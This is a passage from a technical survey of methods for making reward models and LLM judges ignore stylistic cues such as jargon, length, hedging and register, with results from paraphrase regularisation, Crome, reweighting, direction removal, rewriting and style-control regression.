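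They also tested whether the regularised model selects better answers. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. An LLM judge preferred the regularised model's selections in up to 59 percent of comparisons. When the two answers differed in length by at most three tokens, the win rates were 58 and 57 percent for best-of-n on two sets of prompts, and 52 percent when the chatbot was fine-tuned on the selected answers instead. Each of these figures is based on 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52 percent result is indistinguishable from an even split. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own wording.

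### Pairs in which jargon loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to rely less on features such as jargon. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same, so in each new pair a good plain answer beats a worse one with jargon. They did the same for their other four features, mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, and fine-tuned the models on the result.

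Disagreement with the human majority fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon, 22.8 for vagueness and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The increases make sense because the models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training against these preferences moved the models away from human judgments.

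A rough count shows how easily this can happen. In the Skywork data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 percent of the time, or 544 times in 1,000 pairs. Adding 88 pairs in which jargon loses would lower its share of wins to 50 percent. Adding about 1,600 instead would lower it to 21 percent, the share of people who chose jargon in the rewriting experiment. Adding more than that would teach the model to dislike jargon more than people do. These counts ignore the other differences between the answers, which also affect what the model learns.

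Because jargon appears only in the losing answers, the new pairs don't train the reward model to ignore it. The model might also penalize jargon in an answer to a pharmacist's question, where the technical term is the useful part. Adding jargon to the winning answer in half of the new pairs would stop jargon from predicting which answer wins, and would probably bring the model closer to invariance.

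### Ties between answers to the wrong question

Both methods so far need rewritten answers, and rewriting can change the content by accident. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, avoids this by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question. For example, the plain and technical answers about exercise might be paired with "How do I mend a bicycle tyre?" Neither answers the new question, so any remaining difference between them should not affect the score, and the pair is labelled a tie for training.

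A tie contributes this loss, where Δ is the difference between the two scores:

−½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for an answer that wins half the time. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 point and 1.13 for a gap of 2. If a reward model gives technical vocabulary the same bonus on every question, training on these pairs will push the bonus towards zero, even if the developer doesn't know it exists.

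Crome combines the ties with pairs of answers that differ in a quality that should affect the score. A language model lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. Crome then trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a pairwise reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. RRM, an earlier method that also borrows answers from other questions, reached 82.5 percent. On *reWordBench*, the pairwise Crome model was more accurate than RRM after 21 of 23 transformations. Much of that lead comes from Crome's higher accuracy on RewardBench. Crome was only modestly less sensitive to rewording, losing 19.8 percent of its accuracy between the two benchmarks while RRM lost 21.5 percent.

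In the best-of-n tests, when each method picked from 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the standard reward model's in 28 percent of cases and the reverse in 14 percent. With 32 answers, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. Crome's share of the comparisons that weren't ties stayed at about two thirds throughout. Its percentage-point lead grew because the two reward models chose the same answer less often when they had more to choose from.

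Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of tie. One used paraphrases, and another rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the worse answer's style. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while the matched-content ties did best on *reWordBench*. The second result may matter more for register, because *reWordBench* measures how graders respond to changes that should not affect the ranking.

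Training on ties under unrelated questions might not remove a preference for jargon, because a reward model could learn that off-topic answers are all equally bad and still prefer jargon in on-topic ones. This could also be an advantage, since the training would not stop the model from preferring plain language when a ten-year-old is asking. Also, if the language model that writes the list of qualities includes a professional tone, Crome will train the reward model to favour formal answers.

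### Reweighting the data

*Patterning in Practice* leaves the text of the training pairs alone and changes how much each pair counts. It begins with a reward model that already has a bias, and samples many slightly different settings of its parameters that still fit the data. For each setting, the method records the loss on every training pair j and on each RM-Bench difficulty level i. The susceptibility of level i to pair j is

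χᵢⱼ = −Cov(loss on level i, loss on pair j − average training loss)

If the loss on a pair tends to rise and fall with the loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the hard loss. The developer then specifies the desired changes as a list of numbers, t. In the main experiment t was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on easy comparisons and lower losses on normal and hard ones. The weight of pair j is

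ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺t)ⱼ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength. The last step is to train again with these weights. About 5 percent of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and for those the method swaps the winner and loser.

The table shows the effect on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, with accuracy on easy, normal and hard comparisons in that order.

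| RM-Bench domain | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 73.2 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 74.3 / 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3 / 92.2 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 75.4 / 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 / 70.6 / 42.4 | 73.6 / 69.1 / 56.6 |

Overall, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The model gave less weight to length and layout, but normal accuracy fell slightly, so it didn't become better at recognising correct answers. In chat, accuracy no longer depended much on which answer was more elaborate, while in code the method had no effect.

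The bias reversed on harmless requests that sound alarming, where the wrong answer is a refusal and often short. The researchers traced the problem to a small class of training pairs in which a short refusal was the rejected answer, and confirmed this with another experiment. A finer target, with separate numbers for each domain, reduced the overall loss on easy comparisons to 5.6 points but gained only 10.2 points on hard ones. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

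The weights carried over to smaller and larger Gemma 2 models without recalculation, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B. This makes the method easier to reuse but doesn't show that it generalises to new features. RM-Bench provided both the target and the main test, so the gain applies to the biases that RM-Bench measures. Using the method for register would require a similar benchmark in which the wrong answer is sometimes the technical one and sometimes the plain one.

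Collecting better data may be more effective for those who can afford it. The second-generation Skywork reward models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version must have scored at least 78.4 percent on hard comparisons, well above the 56.6 percent here, though the base models also differ.

### Training LLM judges

LLM judges can learn from similar examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write losing answers that contained subtle errors but had a misleading feature, such as confident wording or needless technical detail. To build a judge, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GPT-4o's written reasoning about pairs containing these answers, with 100 examples per type of bias. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and a deduction for a badly formatted one. They also trained reward models to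 score the winning answer above several of these losing answers at once.

The table compares this training with similar training on ordinary pairs. Sensitivity is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after the test added a misleading cue.

| Grader | Sensitivity, ordinary pairs | Sensitivity, misleading pairs added | Accuracy on unaltered items afterwards | Accuracy on altered items afterwards |
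|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The judge's sensitivity was 26.9 percent before any training, so even ordinary training in judging reduced it slightly. For the Qwen reward model, Zhou and colleagues tested the new data and the new objective separately. The data alone reduced sensitivity to 14.4 percent and the objective alone to 30.4 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the data.

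The last two columns show that all three graders were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered items than on the originals. A grader that ignored the misleading feature should be about equally accurate on both. In most of the altered items, the worse answer has that feature, so the graders may have learned to treat confident or technical wording as a sign of a bad answer. The measure of sensitivity can't detect this, because it counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong. The altered items may instead be easier, since the researchers kept many of them only if a strong judge still picked the right answer.

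The three graders also seem to have lost some general ability. On JudgeBench's difficult comparisons, they scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower than their counterparts trained on ordinary pairs. Their results on other benchmarks were mixed, and both reward models improved on RM-Bench.

### Removing a direction

Retraining is unnecessary if the unwanted preference occupies a simple, separate part of the network. Fein and colleagues look for that part in the final hidden state h, from which a reward model calculates its score. To find a direction for hedging, they average the hidden states of answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", subtract the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replace every hidden state with

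h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the hidden state extends along p. With α = 1, the formula removes that component completely.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the score is 0.5 times the first number plus the second. A technical answer has the hidden state (3, 4) and scores 5.5. Its plain equivalent has the hidden state (1, 4) and scores 4.5. The hidden states differ by (2, 0), so p is (1, 0). Removing this direction turns both hidden states into (0, 4), and both answers score 4.

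Now suppose the first number also reflects accuracy a little. Two plain answers, one right and one wrong, have hidden states (2, 4) and (1, 4), and score 5.0 and 4.5. After the removal they also tie at 4. The method can't separate two things that the network represents along the same direction.

In Fein and colleagues' tests, the method reduced the effects of length and hedging, and for three of the five reward models it significantly reduced the effect of an answer's position in a list. They had built the length direction from school mathematics solutions, but it also worked on RewardBench 2. There, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. For Skywork's Llama model, which had penalised long solutions, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as it should when the method corrects a penalty on length. Removing the length direction lowered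 average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, while removing the hedging direction didn't lower it.

After removing the hedging direction, every model preferred direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong, which is close to the ideal ordering for expressions of doubt. But repeating the test with confidence labels shows that removal can easily go too far. The figures are rank correlations between the label a reward model preferred and whether it knew the answer.

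| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen model, but for the two Llama models it destroyed most of a partly useful signal. At α = 1.5, the formula reverses the component at half its original size, and the correlation nearly disappears in all three models. A developer would have to tune the removal strength for each reward model.

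The method did not work well on reward models' tendency to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the models favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues expect similar difficulty with sensitivity to particular language models' styles, arguing that this signal is entangled with content and can come from several sources that depend on the prompt in nonlinear ways.

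Register probably falls between hedging and agreement. The average difference between formal and casual answers would give a direction, and removing it might well reduce a general bonus for formality. But technical language, like agreement, is right for some users and wrong for others. Xu and colleagues also found that even simple cues shifted a judge's hidden states along three to five directions, so removing one direction may not be enough.

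It may be easier to make graders invariant to layout. *Patterning in Practice* compares its results with those of SteerRM, which suppresses internal features associated with markdown and needs no retraining. In its main configuration, SteerRM's largest gain on hard comparisons was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 points on easy ones.

### Rewriting the answers before grading

A developer who can't change the grader can still change its input, most simply by having a language model rewrite every answer in one neutral register before the grader scores it.

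RM-Bench gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If a perfect rewriter made every pair match in style, a reward model's easy and hard accuracy would both move to about its normal accuracy. For the best model of 2024, hard accuracy would rise by 28 points and easy accuracy would fall by 14, so average accuracy would rise by under 5 points. This estimate is optimistic, because a rewriter can't restore the content that the concise versions leave out.

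In practice, rewriters can change an answer's content as well as its style. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase test resembles normalisation because it puts both answers into one model's wording, and reward models may have lost some accuracy there because the paraphrases lost meaning. Rewriters also tend to correct mistakes, which hides them from a grader that is supposed to notice them. In RealMath-Eval, tidying students' solutions did little to fix the marks that were badly wrong.

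Averaging over several rewrites depends less on any one of them. With k registers, the new score is

r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ r(x, Tᵢ(y))

where Tᵢ rewrites an answer into register i. The argument for this is mainly arithmetic. Suppose each register adds its own fixed bonus to the quality of an answer. Every answer then receives the same average bonus, which cancels in any comparison. Take the invented scores of 2.1, 2.6 and 1.4 for the plain, technical and casual answers about exercise. Whichever version the chatbot wrote, its average over the three registers is 2.03, provided that the rewriter can reproduce the other two versions exactly. In practice a rewrite of a vague casual answer will stay vague, and that difference should remain.

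Averaging takes a lot of compute. Best-of-64 normally needs 64 scores per prompt. With three registers it needs 192 scores and up to 192 rewrites, and generating text takes far more compute than scoring it. Both approaches also remove register completely, so neither can reward a plain answer when a child is asking. A developer could let the prompt determine the target register, but the chatbot would still get no credit for choosing it.

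### Instructions and voting

Telling an LLM judge to ignore style takes almost no effort, but the results are mixed. It worked when Usami and colleagues tested equivalent programs, but it failed with essays in slang and barely changed the score gap between technical and plainer research papers. Strict instructions can also make a judge miss real differences in quality. Most reward models can't follow such instructions because their input has no place for them.

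A more elaborate procedure can improve a judge's verdicts without necessarily making the judge ignore style. Soumik compared several procedures on 400 human judgements from MT-Bench. The best one combined a list of criteria with step-by-step reasoning, ran every comparison in both orders, and declared a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained less, and their gains could be due to chance. Flash agreed with people 71.0 percent of the time at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude agreed slightly less often and cost about 15 times as much.

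Some of that improvement may come from the extra ties, since the human labels also include ties. Swapping the order also doesn't remove a preference for markdown, because a judge that always picks the markdown version gives the same verdict in both orders.

### Subtracting style with a regression

Chatbot Arena uses a statistical correction called style control when it ranks chatbots from people's votes. It adds measurable features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

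P(A wins) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + γ(f_A − f_B))

Here θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, f_A and f_B measure a feature of their answers, such as length or the number of lists, and γ is the feature's effect on votes. Fitting the formula to many votes estimates the strengths and γ together, but the ranking uses only the strengths. The same calculation works for votes from an LLM judge.

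This corrects a ranking of chatbots but not the score of any single answer. To correct single scores, a developer can estimate how much reward accompanies a feature and subtract it, but this can overcorrect when style and quality occur together. Suppose answers with technical vocabulary score 0.8 points higher on average, 0.6 because they are more accurate and 0.2 because of the vocabulary itself. A regression that measures only vocabulary attributes all 0.8 points to it. After the subtraction, a technical answer scores 0.6 points lower than an equally accurate plain one, whereas before it scored 0.2 points higher.

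Fein and colleagues compared direction removal with an earlier correction of this general type, which estimates the relation between length and reward over a whole dataset. They applied both to best-of-64 selection on 512 prompts. Direction removal lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and did better than the dataset-wide correction on this measure and on the quality of the selected answers. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and the relation that the dataset-wide correction estimates across prompts may not hold among those answers. Direction removal may also need new examples for each kind of task, since Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from 293 similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

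Register is also harder to measure than length. Biber's features are unstable in short texts, and a regression can only adjust for the features included in it. A control for word length might reduce a bonus for technical vocabulary without reducing a penalty for dialect.

### Choosing a method

The next table compares the methods by cost, how likely they are to work for a register nobody prepared for, and what useful information they might lose.

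| Method | Main cost | Registers not in the training data | Useful signal at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase regularisation | One rewrite per training answer, then training | Promising, since it helped with typos and added text | Some accuracy on ordinary comparisons |
| Pairs in which a feature loses | Labels and rewrites for each feature, then training | Unlikely to help | Jargon or lists that readers want |
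| Crome | Many generated pairs, then training | Promising, since it needs no list of biases | Depends on which qualities the language model lists |
| Reweighting | Sampling, then a second training run | Only what the benchmark measures | Long answers that deserve to win |
| Misleading pairs for judges | Generated pairs, then training | Uncertain | Confidence and detail that are justified |
| Removing a direction | A few hundred examples, no retraining | Needs a direction for each feature | Anything that shares the direction |
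| Rewriting into one register | One rewrite per graded answer | Good, if the rewriter understands the register | Small errors, lost details and fit to the reader |
| Averaging over rewrites | Several rewrites and scores per answer | Good, with the same condition | Fit to the reader |
| Instructions to ignore style | Almost none | Unreliable | Small differences in quality |
| Regression control | Counting features | Only what it counts | Quality that accompanies the style |

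The best choice depends largely on how many answers the grader will score. Someone who runs a benchmark of a few thousand answers can rewrite them all, and people can check a sample for lost meaning. Reinforcement learning may involve millions of answers, so training the grader once makes more sense than rewriting every answer. Removing a direction is the easiest way to test whether a reward model's preference for formal language is simple enough to correct after training.

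None of the training methods fully suits a grader that chooses answers for a particular reader. Paraphrase regularisation, for instance, treats every prompt alike, so training on pairs that differ in register would teach the model to score them equally even when the prompt asks for plain language. One remedy would be to penalise score gaps only on prompts that leave the register open, and to add ordinary preference pairs for prompts that specify one. *RMGAP* already contains material for such preference pairs.
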